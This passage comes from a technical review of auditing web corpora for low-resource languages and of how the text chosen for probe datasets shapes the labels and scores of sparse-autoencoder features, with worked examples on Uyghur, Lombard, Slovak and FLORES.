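| Gilaki, spoken in Iran | 2.1% | 27.2% | 40 of 42 |
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 1,358 of 1,389 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 31 of 35 |

The filter made the Bavarian corpus usable and the Gilaki corpus much better, but it barely improved the Moroccan Arabic corpus. It dropped about 63% of that sample, although 98% was in the wrong language. The contamination score can therefore be far below $m$, so a low score doesn't show that a corpus is clean.

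A language filter can also fail because its own word list contains words from other languages. Penedo and colleagues were surprised to find two terabytes of text labelled as Dagbani, a language with about a million speakers and little presence online. Most of the text was English and German. An earlier filter that required common Dagbani words had removed very little of it. The filter's word list came from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors often copy English articles to translate later, so the list included many English words. With a list from a cleaned copy of that Wikipedia, the filter removed over 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

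The filter kept between 89% and 98% of the genuine documents in the three audits. These figures leave out pages that GlotLID had already missed, and the one for Moroccan Arabic is based on 35 documents. They also don't show what kind of text the filter drops. It may drop short messages, because they have few words, and text that mixes languages or uses spellings absent from the training corpus. If that corpus is mostly scripture, a post about phone repairs is less likely than a sermon to contain a listed word.

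Raw counts add another bias. A word that occurs 500 times in a small language's training text and 100 times in a much larger English collection, perhaps as a surname, has an affinity of 0.83 and falls below the threshold.

Penedo and colleagues noticed some of this in Nigerian Pidgin, where the list was short because so many Pidgin words are also English. They kept rejected pages if the web address contained a term such as "pidgin", "naija" or ".ng". This restored football news and BBC articles in Pidgin, but it can't restore a rejected Pidgin post on an international forum whose address has no such term.

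### Newer identifiers

OpenLID-v3 has a label for text that isn't in any language, and it can recognise Serbian in Latin letters. Fedorova and colleagues also tested a stricter rule that keeps a text only if OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID give it the same label. This rule produced the fewest false positives on their general benchmarks, and the developers of HPLT 4.0 adopted it.

However, the rule can also discard genuine text. On tweets by Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian users, the two tools never gave the same correct label, so the rule would have removed all the genuine text. On Serbian parliamentary speeches, it raised precision from 95.0% to 98.4% but cut recall from 53.8% to 28.8%. Fedorova and colleagues also noticed that rambling, colloquial speech often got the "not a language" label. A corpus filtered this way would be purer, but it would underrepresent the way many people write.

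Other recent tools could help someone check a single language. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that picks the language whose typical word-piece frequencies make a text most probable. It reaches 69% accuracy with five labelled examples per language and 89% with 25, so a few dozen sentences from a speaker might be enough to add a missing language. For text that switches between languages, *MixLID* (2026) labels each token instead of the whole page. For African languages, *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) describes AfroScope, with data for 640 languages, and CommonLingua, a very small model that covers 334.

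General-purpose language models are another option. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested GPT-5 on a sample from their pooled test sets, and it had an F1 of 70.3 over 1,351 languages, compared with 90.0 for GlotLID. Part of GlotLID's lead probably comes from Bible text in the test sets that resembles its training data, and GPT-5 is no longer current. A newer model would be too slow for a whole crawl but could easily label a few thousand passages.

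Any of these is worth testing on a small sample first. In *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a Somali speaker labelled a test set that included 40 Somali texts. A widely used fastText identifier recognised 3 of them. GlotLID recognised 29 and assigned the other 11 to unrelated African languages such as Wolof and Kinyarwanda. An older tool, langdetect, scored highest, but the sample was too small to show that it was better than GlotLID.

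### A procedure, tried on Uyghur

Uyghur is a Turkic language written in Arabic script in China, where Kazakh speakers use a similar script. In *MC²*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) audited the Uyghur part of CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus. They labelled all 654 websites in that part by hand and found that 16% of the data was Kazakh or Arabic. Removing it reduced the Uyghur part from 403 to 338 megabytes. (Their introduction gives 34% for CulturaX, but that figure fits OSCAR, another corpus they checked, which shrank from 220 to 146 megabytes.) Even with 16% contamination, all ten top-activating examples for a feature that responds to Kazakh could come from the mislabelled text.

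Someone starting with the uncorrected corpus could proceed as follows.

1. Run a second identifier, and read the passages on which the two disagree before deleting anything. First check that both have labels for the likely intruders in the right script. Caswell and colleagues' Uyghur corpus was mostly Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, because their identifier only knew those languages in Cyrillic. A second tool with the same gap could easily have confirmed the mistake.
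2. Count the documents that contain no high-affinity words, using a list that excludes words shared with the neighbouring languages. The word for "and" is *we* in Uyghur and *jäne* in Kazakh (in Latin transliteration), so even a short list of such words should separate most full-length pages.
3. Group the documents by website and label the largest sites first. This is practical for a low-resource language because there are so few sites. A site that publishes in both Uyghur and Kazakh has to be divided further, for instance by the part of the address that marks the language edition.
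4. Run an identifier on each line. Kargaran and colleagues flag a document if at least 60% of its lines don't match the label of the whole. This can catch a Chinese article surrounded by Uyghur menus. Very short lines are unreliable, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues discarded those under ten characters.
5. Give a speaker a random sample without showing the labels. If 32 of 200 passages are in the wrong language, the estimate of $m$ is 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 22%. The speaker should also read a separate sample of what the earlier checks rejected, since this is the only way to find out which genuine text they would remove.

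Text rejected from one language's dataset may be useful in another's. Zhang and colleagues recovered 65 megabytes of Kazakh in Arabic script from the Uyghur part of CulturaX, which had no section for Kazakh in that script.

A probe dataset can be much smaller than a training corpus, small enough for a speaker to read in full. A set of 100,000 tokens is about 390 passages of 256 tokens. If passages are as contaminated as documents, the speaker would have to read roughly 19,000 passages from FineWeb2 before filtering to find 390 in genuine Gilaki, but only about 1,400 after filtering. The word list would then mainly determine what the speaker reads first, and the speaker could use some of the time saved to check the documents it rejected.

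## Auditing for boilerplate, templates and missing varieties

A corpus can pass every language check and still be nearly useless for labelling features. The invented encyclopedia of village stubs, for example, has a contamination rate of zero because every stub is in the right language. To find this kind of fault, someone has to read a sample and record what kinds of text it contains.

### A random sample and five labels

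Most recent audits use a method from *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), which checked 205 corpora, each for one language, from five large public datasets. Its 51 volunteers read up to 100 random lines per corpus and labelled each line.

| Label | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Ordinary text in the right language | A full sentence about polynomials |
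| Correct but short | Single words and phrases | "Hay bale" |
| Boilerplate | Right language, little content | "Reference number: 13634" |
| Wrong language | Real text in some other language | Kinyarwanda in a Shona corpus |
| Not language | Codes, broken characters, debris | "TSA PM704" |

(A sixth label, for wrong translations, applies only to corpora of sentence pairs.)

The volunteers found no correct lines in 15 of the 205 corpora, and in 87 fewer than half the lines they checked were correct. Averages weighted by language size had helped to hide this. In mC4, a web corpus with about 100 languages, 93% of the text was correct when languages were weighted by size, but only 72% when all the audited languages were weighted equally.

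These figures overstate the quality of a corpus of stubs, because Kreutzer and colleagues count boilerplate as correct in their totals, so the village encyclopedia would score 100%. They also name three kinds of text that their labels don't identify: unnatural text in the right language, text in a neighbouring dialect, and text produced by bots or machine translation. All three matter for a probe dataset, so auditing one requires a few more checks.

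1. Cut the corpus into passages of the length that the labelling pipeline will use, such as 256 tokens, and draw 100 at random. Drawing whole documents would give a long page no more weight than a short one, although it supplies more passages.
2. Store the web address of each passage, but hide it from the reader.
3. Ask a speaker to give each passage one of the five labels. The speaker should also note any suspected template or translation.
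4. Calculate the share of each label, with an interval.
5. For the correct passages only, record the register (news, scripture, forum, encyclopedia) and the variety of the language. Compare both with the target population.

People who don't know the language can do part of this audit. On corpora from OSCAR, a web collection, volunteers who didn't know the language gave the same label as proficient speakers 98% of the time. On CCAligned, which consists of sentence pairs, the two groups agreed only 79% of the time, even on whether a pair was correct. A non-speaker can usually recognise junk text, but is unlikely to know which variety a passage is in or whether anyone would write that way.

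### When 100 items are enough

Suppose the speaker finds 12 usable passages in 100. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true share. For an observed share $\hat{p}$ in a sample of $n$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat{p} = 0.12$ and $n = 100$, this is $(0.1392 \pm 0.0665)/1.0384$, or about 7% to 20%. The simpler formula $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$ would do almost as well here, but it breaks down at the extremes. If none of the 100 passages were usable, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, where Wilson gives 0% to 3.7%.

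A hundred items are plenty for deciding whether to use a corpus as it stands. A corpus that is at most 20% usable is unsuitable as a probe dataset, and a larger sample would only make that estimate more precise.

A sample of 100 passages is too small to detect rare faults reliably. A spam network that makes up 1% of the passages has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample ($0.99^{100}$). Only 12 passages in this example are usable, so the sample also gives little information about the usable text. If none of the 12 is in a particular regional variety, that variety could still make up as much as 24% of the usable text. To get 100 usable passages, the speaker would have to read about 830.

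The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the speaker mistakes fluent machine translation for ordinary prose, checking a larger sample will not correct the error.

### Lombard

Lombard is a group of related varieties, usually divided into Western and Eastern, spoken by around 3.5 million people in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. It has no single agreed spelling. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) audited the available Lombard corpora in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*. A native speaker of Brescian, an Eastern variety, labelled 100 random items from each corpus. The table gives six of the results, with Wilson intervals added.

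| Corpus | Items | Usable | 95% interval | Boilerplate | Wrong | Eastern spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, paired with English | 8,725,803 | 1% | 0.2–5% | 0% | 99% | 9% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12% | 7–20% | 1% | 87% | 3% |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | 36–55% | 23% | 32% | 13% |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | 3–14% | 93% | 0% | 98% |
| OLDI Seed, paired with Italian | 6,193 | 100% | 96–100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
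| FLORES+ (dev), paired with Italian | 997 | 100% | 96–100% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

HPLT and CulturaX have similar usable shares but need different fixes. Most of the HPLT sample was in other languages, including the related Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese, so better language identification would help. It would not help CulturaX, where every item was in Lombard but almost all were bot-written Wikipedia stubs about towns and public transport stations. HPLT also has far more usable text to recover, roughly 190,000 items (12 per cent of its Lombard section) compared with about 340 in CulturaX.

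The NLLB figure is harder to apply to a probe dataset because it counts usable translation pairs, and a pair with a wrong translation can still contain good Lombard. Short items also count as usable. GATITOS, a word list, scored 93%, but single words give a labelling model very little context.

One of Signoroni and Rychlý's rules makes template-heavy corpora look slightly better than they are. When a template recurred in a sample, the speaker marked its first appearance as correct and only the later ones as boilerplate. Five templates would add five percentage points to the usable share in a sample of 100, but only half a point in a sample of 1,000. An audit for a probe dataset should mark every copy as a template, including the first.

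Signoroni and Rychlý then used spelling to identify the variety, since the two largely correspond in Lombard. Nearly all the corpora lean towards Western spellings. CulturaX is the exception, with 98% Eastern spelling, but it consists almost entirely of bot-written stubs, so the corpora contain almost no real prose in Eastern Lombard. A researcher who pooled them and compared the two varieties would mostly be comparing stubs with ordinary writing.

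The smaller variety shares are rough. Only 13 of the 100 HPLT items were in Lombard, so a 3% share would be less than half an item and can't come from simply counting items. Spelling is also hard to classify. Signoroni and Rychlý merged nine spelling systems into four groups because many items contained no distinctive letters or words.

### Clean text that covers a language badly

In the Lombard audit, all 400 items sampled from FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences used to test language identifiers, were correct. But around 60% used Western spellings and only about 15% Eastern ones. Most of the rest used a system meant for all Lombard, which in practice seems to attract mainly Western writers. Signoroni and Rychlý don't report how many speakers use each variety, so their figures don't show whether 15% is too low. The gap is clearer in OLDI Seed, a set of translated training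 sentences, whose sample also had no errors but contained no Eastern Lombard.

This affects interpretability because researchers use FLORES sentences as a probe dataset. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies language-specific features from the first 100 FLORES sentences in each of ten languages. All ten are large languages, but the same sentences exist in over 200 languages.

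The sentences come from a narrow range of writing. According to *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), the original 3,001 English sentences came from 1,175 articles on three Wikimedia sites, for news, children's books and travel guides. The sentences average about 20 words, and most are about travel. If sentences from the same article are adjacent, the first 100 come from only about 40 articles. The dataset has no conversations, forum posts or stories people tell about their own lives.

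Translation narrows the range further. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, asked one native speaker of each of four languages to check the first 50 sentences of the development set. The speakers judged 34 correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and 1 in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. The Jinghpaw speaker knew of no established word for a motor-racing pit stop, or for spring as a season, since the region doesn't have four seasons. The Japanese translations use a polite register throughout, although news articles and books normally use a neutral one. A researcher studying these sentences could easily mistake features of the polite register for features of Japanese in general.

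*Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024) describes how the creators of FLORES checked their translations. Reviewers scored a 20% sample from 0 to 100, and a language needed 90 to pass. Taguchi and colleagues couldn't find an exact definition of that score, so they made their own, and all four languages they tested fell below 90. They used one judge per language and 50 sentences, so this is weak evidence about FLORES+ as a whole. But it shows how the label "correct" in a five-label audit can hide unnatural text, a category Kreutzer and colleagues had listed as missing.

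Web corpora can have the same problem even after careful cleaning. The pipeline behind *SomaliWeb v1* removed many faults from an already "cleaned" Somali corpus, including exact duplicates that made up 17% of its documents. A native speaker then judged all 20 documents in a random sample of the result to be well-formed Somali. But GlotLID had found no documents in Maay Maay, a mainly spoken sister language, among more than a million. The tool may have missed some, since it also misses a good deal of standard Somali. The corpus also has little conversation, technical writing or long fiction.

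### Registers differ between neighbouring languages

Checking registers by hand is slow, but classifiers can do it for some languages. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) collected 38 million web texts in seven South Slavic languages and used a classifier to assign each a genre. In tests on three of these languages, the classifier's macro F1 ranged from 0.89 (Croatian) to 0.94 (Slovenian).

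News made up over 70% of the Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin texts, but 30–40% of the Croatian and Slovenian ones. Forum posts made up 10–13% of the Bulgarian, Serbian and Slovenian texts and less than 5% of the Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin ones. A feature that responds to informal second-person address, as in "have you tried restarting it?", would therefore be active more often in Serbian than in Macedonian web text even if the model treated the two languages identically. A researcher can avoid this by drawing the same number of passages from each genre in both languages, as long as the smaller corpus has enough forum posts.

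If a language has no tested classifier, a speaker can sort the 100 audited passages into the same genres. Checking the largest websites would also give a fair idea of the mix of genres, because a small language's web often consists of a few news sites, a Bible site and Wikipedia.

### What filters removed from Wikipedia

Wikipedia is often the first choice of text for a small language, and many researchers treat it as a standard of quality. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* by running every non-English edition through filters normally used on messy web text.

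The first filter deleted characters outside a language's official scripts. The second removed articles with exactly the same text as another. The third removed near-duplicates, which were articles with a Jaccard similarity to another article above 0.85. Jaccard similarity is the number of elements (such as words) that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. The filter estimated it with MinHash, a fast method for comparing documents.

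| Filter | Articles removed | Characters removed |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Exact duplicates | 1% | 0.16% |
| Near-duplicates | 28.33% | 8.18% |
| All three | 29.36% | 11.68% |

The losses varied widely between editions. The second filter removed almost 60% of the articles in the Yorùbá edition, many of which contained only the word *Ìtọ́kasí* ("reference"). In Dagbani, 48 pages about different places had identical text. The third filter removed 80% of the articles in the Cebuano edition, which is one of the largest in the world with 6.1 million articles. An earlier estimate was that bots had written 99% of the Cebuano articles. Across all editions, those with more bot articles tended to keep fewer articles after filtering (a correlation of −0.56).

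Small Wikipedia editions can be good. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much of each survived filtering, and 113 of those in the best tier were in languages with very few resources. They suggest that dedicated moderators may be the reason. Researchers therefore have to check each edition separately.

The filters also miss a lot. The script filter can't detect English in a language that uses Latin letters, so it would keep the untranslated English articles in the Dagbani edition. Near-duplicate removal can miss short templates, depending on how it compares texts. Two of the invented village stubs differ only in the village, district and population, but they share just 10 of their 16 distinct words. That gives a similarity of 0.63, well below the 0.85 threshold. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues mask numbers before they compare paragraphs, which would raise the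 similarity to 0.71. Masking the names as well would make the stubs identical. For a probe dataset, it is worth masking both and then counting the distinct passages that remain.

### Machine translation and content farms

Some bad text, mainly machine translation, is non-repetitive, in the right language and reasonably fluent. To estimate how much there is, *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) grouped web sentences that are translations of one another, using 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. A sentence's group spanned 8.6 languages on average in the ten languages with the least text, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most.

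Translations in large groups were probably made by machine. On an automatic quality score, translations in groups of eight or more languages averaged 68.3, against 74.5 for those in groups of two. Linguists classified 22.5% of the English sentences in groups of two as conversation and opinion, compared with 40.1% in groups of eight or more. Thompson and colleagues looked up a sample of these conversation and opinion sentences and found that most came from low-effort articles, such as one with six tips for new boat owners, which someone had apparently written in English and translated in bulk to earn advertising money. A low-resource corpus could therefore contain many translated articles like these and very little that speakers of the language wrote for each other.

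The web pages date from 2017 to 2020, and the study covers only languages that translation systems commonly support. For the 36 smallest of its 90 languages, Thompson and colleagues couldn't calculate what share of all web text has a translation. The claim that much of the web text in the smallest languages is machine-generated is therefore partly an extrapolation.

The problem seems to have grown in more recent crawls. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues inspected the 250 largest websites in their western South Slavic corpora. The bad sites among them, mostly machine-generated or machine-translated, supplied 1% of the texts in the crawl from 2021 and 2022 and 15% in the 2024 crawl. Only about a fifth of the texts in the earlier crawl reappeared in the later one, so an audit of one crawl is weak evidence about the quality of the next.

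### An AI agent audits Slovak

An audit that someone can rerun would help with this. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, had a language model write one for the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which has 26.5 million documents. The model was an agent with search and counting tools and could read at most 300 documents per run. The researchers asked it to find systematic faults without naming any. For each fault, it had to write a selector, a rule that picks out the affected documents by properties such as their web address.

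Three runs produced seven distinct findings, which fall into four groups: a content farm, Czech or mixed Czech and Slovak text, pornographic spam, and a supposed network of machine-translated sites. The content farm was by far the largest, with 1,408,437 documents (5.32% of the corpus) on free subdomains of the hosting service Firebase. Its pages were long, so it supplied 12.3% of the words, which is closer to the share it would have of a probe dataset cut into passages of equal length.

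The farm had passed FineWeb2's filters easily. Its average language score was 0.98, none of its pages counted as heavily duplicated, and 86.6% of it would have stayed in even with stricter thresholds. Its share also varied between crawls. It made up 38.7% of one crawl in 2023 but only 0.39% of the last one in the corpus, so two researchers who built Slovak probe datasets from different crawls could get very different text.

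A native speaker then labelled documents from each finding, mixed with random ones, without knowing which were which. The speaker judged 8% of the random documents to be faulty. For six of the findings the rate was between 53% and 100%, including 74% for the content farm. The seventh, the supposed machine-translated network, had one faulty document out of 14, so the labels didn't support it. Those pages may still be machine-translated, because the speaker judged only whether a document was in Slovak and whether it was junk, and a readable translation would pass both checks.

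The selectors became tests that need no language model. Together they run on the whole corpus in 0.7 seconds, and a test fails if a fault's share exceeds 1.2 times its measured level. They detect only faults that someone has already found. The labels come from one speaker, cover 12 to 21 documents per finding, and don't show how many similar pages each selector misses.

Simpler methods found just as much as the agent runs. Šuppa and colleagues gave the same model four fixed samples of 300 documents each: random documents, those with the lowest language scores, those on which language identifiers disagreed, and those with the most duplicates. From the lowest-scoring sample, the model proposed four selectors that the speaker's labels supported, compared with two or three in each agent run. Using that sample cost $1.03, while the agent runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each. A random sample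 of 300 would contain about 16 pages from the content farm, and the model proposed a selector for the farm after reading one such page.

The agent's main advantage was that it also measured how much of the corpus each fault affected, but a person can do this with a database query once they know the pattern. An agent may also have less to work with in a low-resource language than in Slovak, which has about five million speakers and a large web. For a low-resource language, it therefore makes sense to start with a random sample and a sample of the lowest-scoring pages, and to group suspicious passages by website, though this still requires someone who speaks the language.

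### If noisy text can train a good model

Some evidence suggests cleaning makes little practical difference. In *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?*, Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022) built a Basque corpus, EusCrawl, from 33 hand-picked websites. In a blind audit of 100 documents per corpus, native speakers rated about two thirds of EusCrawl as high quality, but less than a third of mC4 and of CC100, another web corpus. Yet models trained on the three corpora did about equally well on five language-understanding tasks, with average scores of 66.5 for EusCrawl, 67.2 for mC4 and 67.9 for CC100. A model trained on the much smaller Basque Wikipedia scored 58.9. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that a corpus's size and range of topics matter more than its quality.

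Tatariya and colleagues found something similar when they trained small models on raw and filtered Wikipedias in 50 languages. On a topic-classification task, filtering changed most scores by less than 0.05 in either direction. It raised Cebuano's score by about 0.12 and lowered Acehnese's by the same amount, probably because the Acehnese edition started with only 13,000 articles and lost over half of them. But when they adapted a larger multilingual model to Acehnese, filtering raised the score by 0.08.

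These results concern training, where a model sees millions of passages and can learn from the good ones while the stubs do little harm. A probe dataset is used to label features, and each label depends on perhaps ten or forty passages. If most of those come from one template, the labelling model has little else to base the label on. Training scores also can't be used to certify a probe dataset, because they would barely change even if it contained millions of near-identical articles.

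Artetxe and colleagues' other conclusion supports the last step of the audit. EusCrawl, which is mainly news, did worse than the web corpora on the two tasks built from tweets, and they attribute this to its narrower range. They tested only one language, and only on understanding tasks, and the corpora differed in more than quality. A probe dataset of news articles would have the same gap, however well written the articles were.

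As with the stub encyclopedia, the bad text should stay in the probe dataset if the claim is about what the model learned from training on such text. The audit labels are still useful, because a researcher can use them to keep the stubs as a separate group and check whether a feature is also active on other text.

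## How the choice of text changes feature labels and their scores

A template that makes up 1% of a corpus barely changes a corpus-wide average, but it can change a feature label much more. Labelling pipelines usually pick the passages on which a feature is most active, and a small group of unusual passages can supply most of them.

### Why a little bad text can fill the list of examples

Suppose a probe dataset has 10,000 passages, of which 100 follow one template. On the ordinary passages, a feature's activation is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On the template passages, the spread is the same but the mean is 2. The template passages raise the average over the whole dataset by only 0.02.

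The top ten examples are the passages above some cutoff $t$. To find it, set the expected number of passages above the cutoff to ten:

$$9{,}900\,Q(t) + 100\,Q(t-2) = 10,$$

where $Q(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above $z$. The solution is about 3.46, which makes the first term 2.7 and the second 7.3. The template therefore supplies about seven of the top ten examples. To get in, an ordinary passage has to be almost 3.5 standard deviations above its group's average, but a template passage only has to be about 1.5 above its own. That makes any one template passage about 265 times as likely to be chosen.

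| Passages | Share from the template | Extra activation on the template | Template passages in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 standard deviation | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 2 | 9.8 |

Collecting more text of the same quality makes the problem worse (last row). A larger dataset raises the cutoff, and as the cutoff rises, ordinary passages become rare faster than template passages. Showing the labelling model more examples helps a little. With 40 examples from the original 10,000 passages, about 19 would come from the template.

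Real activations aren't normally distributed, because an SAE feature is inactive on most passages and its values on the rest are usually skewed. If the upper tail is exponential, a shift of two standard deviations would put only 0.7 template passages in the top ten. But if the template triples the average activation instead of adding a fixed amount, the number is again about seven. So the calculation can't predict how bad the problem is for a given feature, but a researcher can measure it by counting the template passages in that feature's top ten.

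Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, measured something similar in an early language model. They ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through BERT and listed the ten that most activated each of the 768 neurons in its last layer. The most unusual 1% of the questions, those furthest from the others in BERT's representation, took 48% of the places on these lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of nested quotation marks, appeared on 56 of the lists. These questions were odd rather than repetitive, so the comparison with template text is inexact.

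### Two English features with examples from one collection

This may have affected some published labels. Andrylie and colleagues show two English features from the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The first, mentioned earlier, has a label about filler words and hesitations, and in its examples people say "um" and "uh" and forget someone's name. The second has a label about structural elements of formal or factual writing, and its examples include a sentence on how to send comments about classified reports to the GAO, the US government's audit office. Andrylie and colleagues conclude that the two features distinguish between styles of text.

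All the displayed examples for both features come from XNLI, one of the three collections in the probe dataset. Judging by those examples, XNLI contains transcribed phone calls and government reports, so the two labels could simply describe two of its sources. Both features met the study's requirement of being active in at least 98% of the English examples, so each label may describe only the text on which its feature is most active, phone calls for one and official prose for the other.

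This interpretation rests on a single figure, and not all of the examples fit it. The examples for the "formal" feature include what look like a film review and a line from a detective novel. The difference in strength between styles could also be a real property of the model. Running both features on phone transcripts and official reports from other sources would help settle this. If the first feature still peaks on filler words, its label is at least partly right.

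The labels of some Korean features are harder to defend. Two labels refer to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. Their features passed the same 98% filter, and very few Korean texts are about Sejong, so a few strong examples probably determined the labels.

A feature's top examples can even come from a different language than the one it is classified under. A feature that Andrylie and colleagues classify as Japanese is strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. This can happen because they classified features by how often they are active in each language, but gave the labelling model the examples with the highest activation values. They warn that such labels may be biased towards the other language. Similarly, a feature that is active mostly in a low-resource language could get its label from a few strong examples in English.

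### Changing the text while keeping the model

More direct evidence comes from experiments that keep the model fixed and change the text. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with BERT, using the Quora questions, two sets of sentences from Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. On the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active on questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top examples were sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they were about characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who saw only one of these lists would have had a clear and plausible label for the neuron.

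Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held a neuron's top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions in BERT's activations, which we have no particular reason to expect the model to use. For each direction, annotators looked at the ten sentences that lay furthest along it, and they found patterns in 82% of these sets. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction means anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten furthest in any direction will often be neighbours with something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so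 the neighbours found in one dataset differ from those found in another.

Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most unusual 1% or 10% of the Quora questions, but the patterns still differed between datasets. Likewise, labels based on an encyclopedia could hold only for encyclopedias even after its stubs are removed.

These results are from 2021 and concern neurons and whole sentences. SAE features are supposed to be more specific, and some of BERT's directions were stable too. In 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs tested, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose in all four datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the problem is less serious when the examples are varied. It studies neurons that promote one particular next word, using examples for each neuron from at least two sections of the Pile, such as web pages and code.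 A pattern that recurs across sections is better evidence, but by the paper's own account a neuron could still peak in only one kind of text. Many low-resource languages may not have a second kind of text to compare.

The term "probe dataset" comes from research on image models. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) labelled the neurons of a scene-classification network using two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, in which people had already marked the objects. The method named each neuron after the object it matched best. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two collections. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

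When Ramaswamy and colleagues checked how well neurons matched the label from the other image collection, the score was usually too low to count as a match, so most of these neurons don't seem to respond to both labelled objects, such as pool tables and horses. They suspect the labels differ because the collections show each object at different rates. Dogs are in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images, and when the researchers used Pascal to explain why the network recognises corn fields, "dog" was one of the main concepts.

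They found a similar problem when they started from a concept and looked for the matching direction in the network. For each of 32 concepts, they learned one direction from each of the two collections. Each direction recognised its concept well in its own collection, but a concept's two directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (identical directions would score 1). A good score on the probe dataset therefore doesn't show that a direction would work on other images.

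### When the SAE's own training text is the problem

In those experiments, the text changed only the components' labels, but the text used to train an SAE also affects which features exist. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one on 400 million tokens of the Pile and the other on 400 million tokens of chat logs, with all other settings identical.

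Each SAE did better on its own kind of text. On chats, the chat SAE captured 81% of the variation in the model's activations and the Pile SAE captured 75%. On the Pile, the chat SAE captured 74% and the Pile SAE 81%. The difference was much larger for the refusal of harmful requests, which is common in chats but rare on web pages. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to represent the model's refusal direction better than one feature from the chat SAE did.

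Kissane and colleagues interpreted the features of both SAEs with the same chat text, so the labelling text can't explain the difference. They attribute it to the limited number of features in an SAE (about 32,000 here), because using one for something rare in its training data improves the SAE little. They trained only one SAE on each dataset and tested one small model, but they cite several other studies that found the same pattern.

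Much of a low-resource language is rare in the text used to train SAEs. If an SAE was trained on almost no Quechua, it may have no feature for a Quechua construction that the model represents well, and a better probe dataset can't produce a label for a missing feature. A researcher who finds only vague features for Quechua should therefore check the SAE's training text before concluding that the model represents the language poorly.

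### Four corpora and four scores

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of the labelling pipeline. They used SAEs for two models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger, multilingual Apertus-8B, and labelled the same features from four corpora: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and code from GitHub. They took 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each corpus. For every feature and corpus, a language model wrote a label from the ten sequences that activated the feature most.

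They then gave each label the simulation, detection and fuzzing scores described earlier, plus a fourth score called purity. To measure purity, a language model rates how clearly each sequence expresses the label's concept. A label scores high if the sequences that activate the feature most are also the ones that clearly express the concept.

To measure how well the scores held up, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

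$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's scores across conditions, such as the four corpora. The ICC is 1 if each feature's score is the same on all four corpora, and 0.5 if a feature's score varies as much across corpora as scores vary between features. Van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor.

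They also varied which ten of the top 100 examples the labelling model saw (drawn at random), which model wrote the label, and how the label was worded.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.151 | 0.414 | 0.028 | 0.155 |
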